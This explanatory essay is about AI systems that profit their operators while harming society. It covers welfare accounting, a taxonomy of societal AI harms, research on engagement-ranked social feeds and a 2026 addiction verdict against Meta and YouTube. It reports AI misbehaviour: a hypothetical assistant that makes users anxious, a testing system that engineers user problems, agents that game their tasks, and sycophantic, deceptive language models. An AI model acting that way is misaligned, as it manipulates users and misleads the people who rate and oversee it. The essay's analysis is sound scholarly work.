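# AI systems that profit their operators but harm society, and commercial AI used as a weapon

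## What it means for an AI system to do more harm than good

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence to rank posts, set prices, decide insurance claims and talk with customers. Such a system can do what its operator (the body that deploys it and sets its goal) wants and still leave people in general worse off. It may gradually harm its own users or harm people who never used it, and sometimes a third party gets access to it and uses it against somebody else. It usually does some good as well, or nobody would use it. A system has negative societal utility if everyone's gains and losses, compared with what would have happened otherwise, add up to less than zero.

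*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws the distinction this question depends on, between direct and social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals fit those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In the paper's example of a system with direct but not social alignment, a man named Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, measured by recorded activity such as clicks, shares and time spent. The model succeeds, but Mark finds out that it has also caused a stark increase in political polarisation, and he does not change course.

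They also tell a second version of the story, in which Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Direct alignment has now failed too, because the goal he gave the model left out something he cared about. The feed and the damage are the same in both versions, and only what Mark cares about differs. The two kinds of alignment would be the same for an operator who cared about everyone equally, but few operators do. Engagement is also a tempting target because it is easy to count. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, warned that clicks and watch time often leave out human wellbeing and can work against it, though how far this happens in real feeds is an empirical question.

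An AI system can fail at social alignment and still do more good than harm. Korinek and Balwit state explicitly that society need not reduce every side effect to zero, since a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having. Mark's network might also be worth having despite the polarisation, even if it is worse than it could be. Finding out requires adding up its benefits and harms.

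### The accounts

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that nobody pays for. *POTs* (2018), a paper on "protective optimization technologies", gives the example of traffic-beating apps such as Waze, whose heavy use can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those without the app. Externalities can also be positive, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than its developer earns from it. Korinek and Balwit extend the term to customers whom a system tricks into buying. It is clearer to count those losses separately from externalities, together with *internalities*, which are costs people impose on themselves through choices they would not endorse on reflection. An example is the hour of sleep someone loses by scrolling through a feed late at night.

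*Consumer surplus* is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. A *transfer* moves money from one party to another without changing the total. The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, the *Green Book* (2026), defines a transfer as money that changes hands with no good or service in return, and treats the payer's cost and the recipient's benefit as equal and opposite. Some externalities are largely transfers. For example, if automation pushes down wages, workers lose and employers save. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality* because it works only through prices.

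With those terms in place, the bookkeeping fits on one line:

**change in social welfare = operator's profit + users' net gain + outsiders' net gain**

Each term is a change from the baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. "Users" covers everyone who deals with the operator, including advertisers, and their net gain is consumer surplus minus any internality. Payments between the parties cancel out. Suppose a product is worth *v* to its user, costs *c* to supply, sells at price *p*, carries an internality *i* and does harm *e* to outsiders. The operator gains *p − c*, the user gains *v − i − p*, and outsiders lose *e*. The total is *v − i − c − e*, which doesn't depend on the price.

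In an invented example, a million people subscribe to a video app at $60 a year, and each costs the company $20 to serve, so the company makes a profit of $40 million. Subscribers behave as though the app were worth $90 a year to them, which would put them $30 million ahead, but it keeps them up at night, and on reflection each would value that harm at $25 a year. Their net gain is therefore $5 million. Meanwhile, people on the app harass others who have never subscribed, and those targets lose $70 million in total. The overall result is 40 + 5 − 70, or minus $25 million. The company is profitable and its customers are slightly better off and keep paying, but society would be richer without the product. Raising the price to $80 would shift $20 million from subscribers to the company and leave the total unchanged, as long as the same people kept subscribing. If the outsiders had lost only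 $40 million, the total would have been plus $5 million, but neither the company nor its subscribers have a reason to record those losses.

Suppose a retailer sells 10 million units of a product at $100 each, and each unit costs it $80. It installs pricing software that raises the price to $112, and sales fall to 9.8 million. Buyers lose $118.8 million, of which $117.6 million is the extra $12 on each unit they still buy and $1.2 million is the benefit forgone by people who stop buying. The retailer's profit rises from $200 million to $313.6 million. The net loss to society is $5.2 million, so treating the buyers' loss as society's loss would overstate it by a factor of more than twenty.

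The transfer still matters. The UK government requires its officials to show transfers when they analyse who ends up better or worse off, even though transfers cancel out in the total. It also warns that entering a transfer as both a cost and a benefit, which officials may do, pushes the ratio of benefits to costs towards one. A project with benefits of $300 million and costs of $100 million has a ratio of 3. Adding a $1 billion transfer to both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.2 but leaves the difference at $200 million. The difference is therefore the better guide to whether the total is positive or negative.

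Revenue is a poor guide to whether an AI system does more harm than good, and so is gross domestic product (GDP), which counts what people pay for without subtracting the harm. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, argues that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value. A critical essay, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, reports that in his illustrative figures such tasks add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72%. The essay objects that he ignores possible gains from good new tasks.

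Private returns can also lead to too little investment in AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only look like success, and assumes that this diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits everybody. Each investor takes that probability as given. In a one-sector economy the result can be too much AI capacity, in which case a small coordinated cut makes people better off. With two sectors the market can instead build too little, as it does in Pinter's numerical example, because adding AI capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws the agents there back to useful work. The agents in this model fail their owners as well as outsiders, so both kinds of alignment fail at once. But even when AI systems are obedient,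 an unpriced harm shows only that the market can't be relied on to build the right amount of AI capacity, and it takes further work to learn whether it builds too much or too little.

### Whose losses count for how much

Adding up dollars at face value is an ethical choice. A *social welfare function* combines the well-being of individuals into one score for society. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility with equal weight: *W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ*. Korinek and Balwit explain that if each person's utility rises linearly with consumption, the sum is total consumption, regardless of who consumes. The accounts above rest on this assumption of linear utility.

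Weights can relax the assumption that a dollar counts equally for everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines the welfare of a deployed model as a weighted sum, *U(θ) = Σ wₙUₙ(θ)*, where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *wₙ* for the weight on person *n*. Choosing the weights is the hard part. In the pricing example, suppose the shoppers are poorer than the retailer's owners and a dollar to a shopper counts for 1.5 times as much. This change in weighting alone raises the social loss from $5.2 million to $64.6 million.

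A Rawlsian function, after the philosopher John Rawls, goes much further and scores a society by its worst-off member: *W = min(u₁, …, uₙ)*. It can disagree with the utilitarian function about whether a system does harm. If a system moves three people from a utility of 10 each to 16, 16 and 7, the utilitarian total rises from 30 to 39, but the Rawlsian score falls from 10 to 7. If a system instead moves three people from 20, 20 and 4 to 15, 15 and 6, the utilitarian total falls from 44 to 36, but the Rawlsian score rises from 4 to 6.

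No voting procedure will settle which rule is right. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings into a consistent social ranking is to let one person dictate. Adding utilities avoids Arrow's result only by assuming that one person's gain and another's loss can be measured on a common scale. Korinek and Balwit also worry that a welfare score can miss duties and rights altogether; surveillance that nobody ever notices, for example, might score quite well.

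Their fallback is a partial ordering. People who disagree about much else still agree, or nearly agree, that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad, and a socially aligned system should at least respect the comparisons they agree on. When nearly everyone gains or nearly everyone loses, any sensible rule gives the same verdict. Other verdicts depend on which rule the analyst uses, whether or not the analyst states it.

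### Compared with what

Whether an AI system does more harm than good depends on what it is compared with. The baseline could be a world without the system or a world with a feasible, safer version of it. Suppose a chatbot leaves society $10 million better off than no chatbot would, but the same company could have released a version that left society $35 million better off. The chatbot it released produces a net gain of $10 million by the first baseline and a net loss of $25 million by the second. Both figures are correct, but an operator will naturally cite the gain and a critic the loss.

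When the UK government appraises a proposal, officials must always keep "business as usual", the outcome if current arrangements continue, on the final shortlist as a benchmark. They must also draw up a wide range of other options, because someone who compares a single proposal with doing nothing may overlook a better one. Business as usual includes whatever would take the AI system's place. Without an AI claims system, a human adjuster with faults of their own decides the claim, and people who leave one feed may open another.

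*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) uses a simulation to show how the choice of rule and the choice of baseline work together. In the simulation, 500 individuals meet in pairs and play a one-off game with randomly drawn payoffs. Ordinary players see the payoffs with noise, while players who adopt AI see them exactly, and the AI can predict what an unaided opponent will do. Players tend to copy others who are doing better, but only those who have accumulated enough payoff can adopt AI. A "selfish" AI takes the best payoff for its owner. A "human conscious" AI seeks gains for its owner while trying, on average, not to leave unaided opponents worse off than another human would have. A "utilitarian" AI maximises the two players' combined payoff.

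| Simulated world | Average payoff, non-adopters | Average payoff, adopters | Average payoff, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 149 | – | 149 |
| Selfish AI, adopted by 25% | 31 | 510 | 151 |
| Human conscious AI, adopted by 40% | 172 | 168 | 170 |
| Utilitarian AI, adopted by 100% | – | 378 | 378 |

The selfish system barely changes the overall average, which is 151 points with it and 149 in a world without AI. Spread over the whole population, adopters gain about 90 points per person and non-adopters lose about 88, so the adopters' benefit is almost entirely a transfer from non-adopters. The change is negligible by a utilitarian count, but disastrous by the standards of anyone who cares most about the people at the bottom, because the average non-adopter loses nearly four-fifths of their payoff. The selfish system's overall average is also 19 points lower than that of the human conscious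 alternative.

The word "feasible" is a problem because an alternative can be feasible to build and still have no buyers. When Fernandes and colleagues let all the types of AI compete in a toy model, the selfish one spread to 54% of the population. Early adopters pulled so far ahead that the rest could no longer afford to join, and non-adopters ended up with an average payoff of minus 104. Players never freely adopted the utilitarian AI, and those who had it always did better by dropping it. The researchers conclude that the kinder policies would need outside regulation to take hold. The model's payoffs are made up, so it is not evidence about any real product, but it does raise the question of what would make an operator choose a safer version proposed as the baseline.

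### Who is responsible

The accounts give the size of a harm but not who caused it or whether they meant to. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI by these two factors, using yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology.

Critch and Russell first ask whether any unified group is mainly accountable for the harm. If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were later able to reverse the loss. If an accountable group exists but did not expect a major impact on society, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", which includes laboratory leaks and the surprise repurposing of a research prototype. If the group expected a major impact but foresaw no substantial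 risk, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". For this type, Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that learns to make its users anxious about one another, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions.

Type 4 is *wilful indifference*, in which the creators anticipate harm and do not want it for its own sake, but let it happen as a side effect of profit or influence. In the illustrative story, an automated testing system at a fictional company, X-corp, finds that the company can win more users by getting existing users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them brings in outside auditors, who cannot reach a conclusion because the testing system is too opaque. No regulation requires the system to be intelligible, and the company carries on.

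In the same scheme, the harm from Mark's system is Type 3 if he is dismayed to learn of the polarisation, but becomes Type 4 if he learns of it and does not care, even if the code stays the same. A harm can therefore change type because someone inside the company reads a report. X-corp's story also shows why a company might prefer that nobody write such a report, so Critch and Russell want firms with large numbers of users to keep accounts of how they affect those users' wellbeing. Their scheme classifies only harms, not benefits, and a company can be wilfully indifferent to a real injury while its product still does more good than harm overall.

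The last question, for creators who intend harm, is whether they act for a state. If not, the harm is Type 5, *criminal weaponisation*. If so, it is Type 6, *state weaponisation*, which covers war, civil war and law enforcement. Critch and Russell report the argument that drones might one day fight each other in battles without casualties, and reply that the same technology is not far from the mass killing of people.

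In Critch and Russell's tree, Type 5 covers AI whose creators intend to hurt someone. Yet their examples are a delivery-drone algorithm that someone repurposes to carry explosives and a therapy algorithm that someone alters to inflict trauma. The creators of those products intended no harm, so the tree's own questions would place the products somewhere in Types 2 to 4. Asking about the maker's intention and the user's intention separately resolves the inconsistency.

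*Weaponisation* is the use of a system to injure, defraud, coerce or manipulate people. It is intended when the maker built or sold the system for that purpose, as with targeting software sold to an army. It is unintended when the maker built and sold the system for something else and a buyer or a thief used it against people. "Unintended" describes only the maker, since a fraudster who uses a commercial chatbot intends the harm. Lack of intent is little excuse once the maker learns of the misuse and keeps selling the system without precautions, because that is wilful indifference again.

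*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a paper on national security, defines AI weaponisation more broadly. Its definition includes a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to help materially with either. A system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws therefore counts, whatever its developer says it is for, but a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets does not. The paper includes capability because intent is hard to prove and waiting for proof does nothing to prevent harm. That reasoning is sound for writing export controls, but when weighing a system's harm against its good, it is better to count capability and use separately. An unused capability is a risk, measured by multiplying the probability of misuse by the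 damage it would cause, whereas the losses of victims of actual use count in full.

Those losses can outweigh large benefits to ordinary users. Suppose a product gives 10 million people a benefit worth $20 each, or $200 million in all, but one user in 10,000 uses it to do $250,000 of damage to others. Those 1,000 people cause $250 million of harm, so the net effect is negative even though 99.99% of users did nothing wrong. That result can change depending on how the analyst counts gains and losses. Theft transfers money from victim to thief, so an analyst who counts the thief's gain as a benefit will find a much smaller loss than one who doesn't. The baseline also matters, because if the same 1,000 people would have done most of the damage with other tools, only the extra damage should be attributed to the product.

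## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Mark's social network is fictional, but the feeds that billions of people read work in much the same way. Their owners make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more ads. Most large platforms use records of what people click to decide which posts to show. Whether the resulting feed is good for users and for everyone else depends on how closely clicks track value. Theorists have modelled this question, and several research teams have tested it on real users.

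### How the ranking works

When someone opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely this particular person is to click on each post, like it or share it. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds up the results:

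**score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share)**

The post with the highest score goes to the top. The software then records what the person does, and the company retrains the model on those records, so the posts a feed shows now affect the model's later predictions.

In this invented example, the company gives a click a weight of 1, a like 2 and a share 10. The last column shows how much the average person who sees each post would, on reflection, value it.

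| Post | P(click) | P(like) | P(share) | Score | Worth to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: angry post about a politician | 10% | 2% | 3% | 0.44 | –2 cents |
| B: guide to fixing a leaking tap | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.28 | +5 cents |

The feed puts post A first. If 90% of users see the first post and 50% see the second, this order gives the company an average score of 0.536 per user, compared with 0.472 with post B first. The company gets about 14% more engagement, but the average user gets 0.7 cents of value instead of 3.5. Users are still better off than with no feed, so they are harmed only in comparison with the better feed the company could have shown them. Cutting the weight on shares from 10 to 1 would put post B first, with a score of 0.19 to post A's 0.17, without changing the model's predictions.

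Retraining can widen the gap. Because Post A sat at the top, more people saw it and clicked on it, so the new training data contains more evidence that angry posts attract clicks. Engineers can correct for a post's position, but people who write posts still notice what spreads and write more of it. Milli and colleagues warn that the long-run effect of a ranking may therefore be larger than a snapshot suggests.

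### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. The host has relied on *revealed preference*, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. The platform in the paper's model can make the same mistake even though it wants only to make users happy, because it can see only what they do.

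The user in the model has two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive. An item in the feed is worth *v* on average to System 2 for as long as it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, System 1 goes straight on to the next with probability *p*, regardless of what System 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". A visit therefore has a worthwhile phase followed by a compulsive one, in which the items are worth nothing to the user but still cost *W* each:

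**average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**user's average net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

System 2 doesn't open the app if the net gain would be negative. The results below are for *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

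The platform sees only the middle column, which keeps improving until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with a net gain of exactly zero. At that level, the harm from the compulsive phase, an internality, cancels everything the user gained from the visit. Such a feed therefore does more harm than good if outsiders lose more than the company earns.

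A longer visit can also mean that the posts have improved. If the platform left *p* at zero and raised *q* to about 0.93, the visit would also last 14 items, but the user would gain 7 instead of 1. A company can't tell these two feeds apart from session length alone, but it could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stayed.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose moreish posts are also more enjoyable, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The user is then best off at *p* = 0.5, with a net gain of 6. Maximising engagement still pushes *p* too high, to about 0.9, where the gain is zero again. More generally, the most engaging content can differ from the best content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds people longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. When no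 content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, ranking by engagement is close to the best a platform could do.

The model assumes that users know what a visit will be worth on average and stay away if they expect to lose. This assumption favors platforms, because it means the feed can never leave users worse off on average than having no feed. Real users who underestimate how long they will scroll could be worse off with the feed than without it. The model also leaves out addiction in the stricter sense, in which past use changes how much a person needs later.

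### Leaving something out of the objective

Engagement ranking could go wrong even if people clicked only on what they valued, because clicks don't reflect everything that matters about a feed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that matter to the person it acts for. In one example, the designer of a feed cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Because diversity and wellbeing are hard to measure, the designer tells the system to maximise only ad revenue and the quality of engagement.

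Suppose the feed starts at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for wellbeing, a total of 16, and none of these scores can fall below zero. Optimisation at first raises the total, which reaches 20, the maximum possible, when all four scores are 5. The system continues because it can still raise revenue and engagement quality by lowering diversity and wellbeing. It finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is now 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the score the system was maximising, revenue plus engagement quality, rose throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

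Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete objective leads to this kind of decline, whatever the method of optimisation, under these assumptions:

- More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so that raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.
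- The system pursues the same objective for as long as it can make progress on it.

If the missing attribute can fall far enough, the person ends up below any given level of wellbeing. The loss in the example above was modest only because diversity and wellbeing could not fall below zero.

The assumption that nobody changes the objective is the least realistic one for a real feed, because companies adjust their weights often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such changes can solve the problem. Each step is an improvement if the person keeps updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, and if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. This secures only direct alignment, because a company that cares about nothing but revenue has no reason to correct an objective that leaves out everyone else's losses.

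### Why extreme posts rise

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) traces the success of extreme or false posts to the people who share most. In its model, people look for news about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial beliefs and the signals in the news items are both scattered around the truth. Most people prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, they may like or share an item, but only if it is close to what they already believed, and people with extreme beliefs do this more often. The platform gives an item one point for each click and *η* extra points for each like or share, then ranks items by total points, highest first.

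When *η* is zero, clicks cluster around the truth. As *η* rises, items at the extremes collect more points and move up the page, where moderates click on them too. In simulations, as *η* rose from 0 to 100, the average distance between what people read and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also increased, so the platform has a reason to raise *η*, even though nobody in the model is trying to mislead anyone.

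The result reverses if extreme people are no more inclined to share than anyone else. Most people in the model start out near the truth, so their shares move accurate items up the ranking, and a higher *η* reduces both misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which shares are concentrated at the political extremes for national news and politics but not for sport or entertainment. The same weight on shares could therefore be harmless for football news but damaging for election news.

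In January 2018, Facebook gave much more weight to shares and reactions in an update called "Meaningful Social Interactions". Germano and colleagues used the change as a real-world test, comparing survey answers from before and after. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to everyone else, to place themselves outside the political mainstream. In the United States, the shift among Facebook users relative to users of other social media was between 4 and 7 points. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook. People who get their politics online may also have changed for other reasons in the months around a national election, but the Italian result still holds when the researchers exclude interviews from the run-up to the vote.

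### What the ranking puts in front of people

Experiments on real feeds support the claim that engagement ranking promotes hostile political posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet. Of the political tweets that the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological set. The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side.

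Overall, though, they rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). They rated the political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so at least in politics, it was holding people's attention with posts they said they didn't want.

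Milli and colleagues also sorted the same tweets by users' *stated preferences*, or what people say they want when asked. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. Such a feed might please its users without helping the people they are angry with. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

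William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, May 2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply ranking algorithms, to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Users of the engagement feed came to see their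 network as more hostile to the other party.

But the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. This counts against the theory that users learn hostility from their feeds and pass it on. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, an earlier set of studies with 7,295 participants, did link engagement ranking to stronger intentions to post moral and emotional political content. However, those participants used a simulated platform, and stating an intention to post has no consequences. The Bluesky result is a better guide to behaviour, at least over two months and among a left-leaning group of users.

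### Whether feeds change what people think

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. They also found no change in attitudes in related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed users less from like-minded sources.

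Germano and colleagues offer two reasons why these experiments might have missed an effect. The experiments lasted about three months, and they changed the feeds of a small share of users, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently. Both points are fair, but they aren't evidence that there was an effect.

A newer experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another explanation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,965 users who completed a study that paid them to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider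 important, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it could have found no effect even if the algorithm had already changed users' political opinions.

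Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing or on *affective polarisation* (hostility towards people in the other party). Counting a move to the right as a harm to society would also mean taking a political side. The study is good evidence that a company's ranking can influence its users' politics, but it provides little evidence about whether the feed does more harm than good.

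Experiments that target hostile posts directly have shifted affective polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model flagged posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more for others. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had faded by the final survey.

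The effect doesn't seem to grow with time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that appeal to both parties, for example, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between users' feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might have a larger effect. The evidence so far supports a small effect of feeds on how people feel about their political opponents and no measurable effect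 on their wellbeing.

### What a calmer feed costs the company

Companies have a reason to resist calmer feeds if those feeds lose them money. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested the effect of calmer feeds in the summer of 2022 with a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. On Facebook, those users spent about 9% less time per day and saw fewer ads, one of the researchers reports in ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The posts they wrote were also less toxic, which seems to conflict with the Bluesky result. Some of the lost time went to other platforms such as Reddit, so part of the company's loss was a gain for its competitors rather than a loss to society.

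The researchers then asked whether users had lost anything of value. They showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity, recorded whether each person clicked to see the comments, and asked how much they would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Greater toxicity made people 18% more likely to click, but its effect on the payment they asked for was mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. Post A in the example above is therefore plausible, but not typical of everything a platform would call toxic.

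Other experiments found a smaller drop in engagement, or none. Piccardi and colleagues saw no significant change in time spent, likes or shares, although their study was too small to rule out a modest change. Stray and colleagues found that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray told Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, that the team doesn't know why. On Bluesky, people with the "diversified" feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed. The toxicity experiment may have reduced engagement more because it hid posts and left people with less to read, whereas the others mostly rearranged the feed or put in other content.

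The choice of baseline depends partly on how much a company loses by showing a better feed. If it loses little or nothing, the safer version is clearly feasible, and the harm from the current feed is largely avoidable. If users spend 9% less time on the platform, a company competing for advertisers will probably not adopt the better feed unless someone forces it to.

### The Los Angeles verdict

These experiments lasted months at most and dealt mainly with adults and politics. A Los Angeles jury considered the effects of years of use on a 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified only as Kaley or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health struggles. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages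 and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the products' design, especially endless scrolling and videos that play automatically, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, such features raise *p*. The defendants repeatedly objected that the case was straying into content. Meta also said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

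In early June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube followed on July 13, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). As of mid-July neither company had set out its arguments to the appeal court. The outcome could affect thousands of similar lawsuits. Meta also plans to appeal a $375 million penalty from New Mexico, where a jury found the day before the Los Angeles verdict that its platforms harm children's mental health and safety.

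The Los Angeles verdict is evidence that a feed's design can seriously injure a user, but it can't establish that the feed does more harm than good. The jury had no reason to add up what other users gained, what the companies earned or what outsiders lost, and people who sue are not a random sample of users. Half of the $6 million award is punitive, so the jury valued the harm itself at $3 million. If a platform gave 100 million people a net benefit of $20 a year each, or $2 billion in all, it would take about 670 injuries like Kaley's each year to cancel that out. One trial can't show whether the actual number is higher or lower.

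## Language models trained to please and persuade

A feed ranks existing posts, whereas a *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its own text. Companies train these models partly on which answers people prefer, so approval is a proxy objective, as engagement is for a feed. This proxy works well when people prefer true and useful answers, but badly when they prefer *sycophancy*, a model's excessive agreement with its users, or can't tell that a claim is false.

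### How training on approval works

A new model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with several "reward signals" and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

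The simplest version has one signal. The model writes two answers, a person picks one, and the company trains the model to write more like it. Suppose a share *s* of the model's answers are flattering, and a flattering answer beats a frank one with probability *w*. If the model learns to match the chosen answers exactly, one round of training gives:

**new share of flattering answers = s + s(1 − s)(2w − 1)**

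Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering at first, and people pick a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. One round of training on these choices raises the flattering share to 11.8%, ten rounds raise it to 43%, and twenty to 85%. A mild preference can therefore produce a heavily flattering model that nobody asked for. If people picked the frank answer 60% of the time, the same training would make flattery rarer.

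Deception can spread in the same way when the people choosing can't check the facts. A shopper comparing two descriptions of a watch case may prefer the one that mentions soft silicone, without knowing that the manufacturer never said what the case is made of.

### Winning customers, votes and likes

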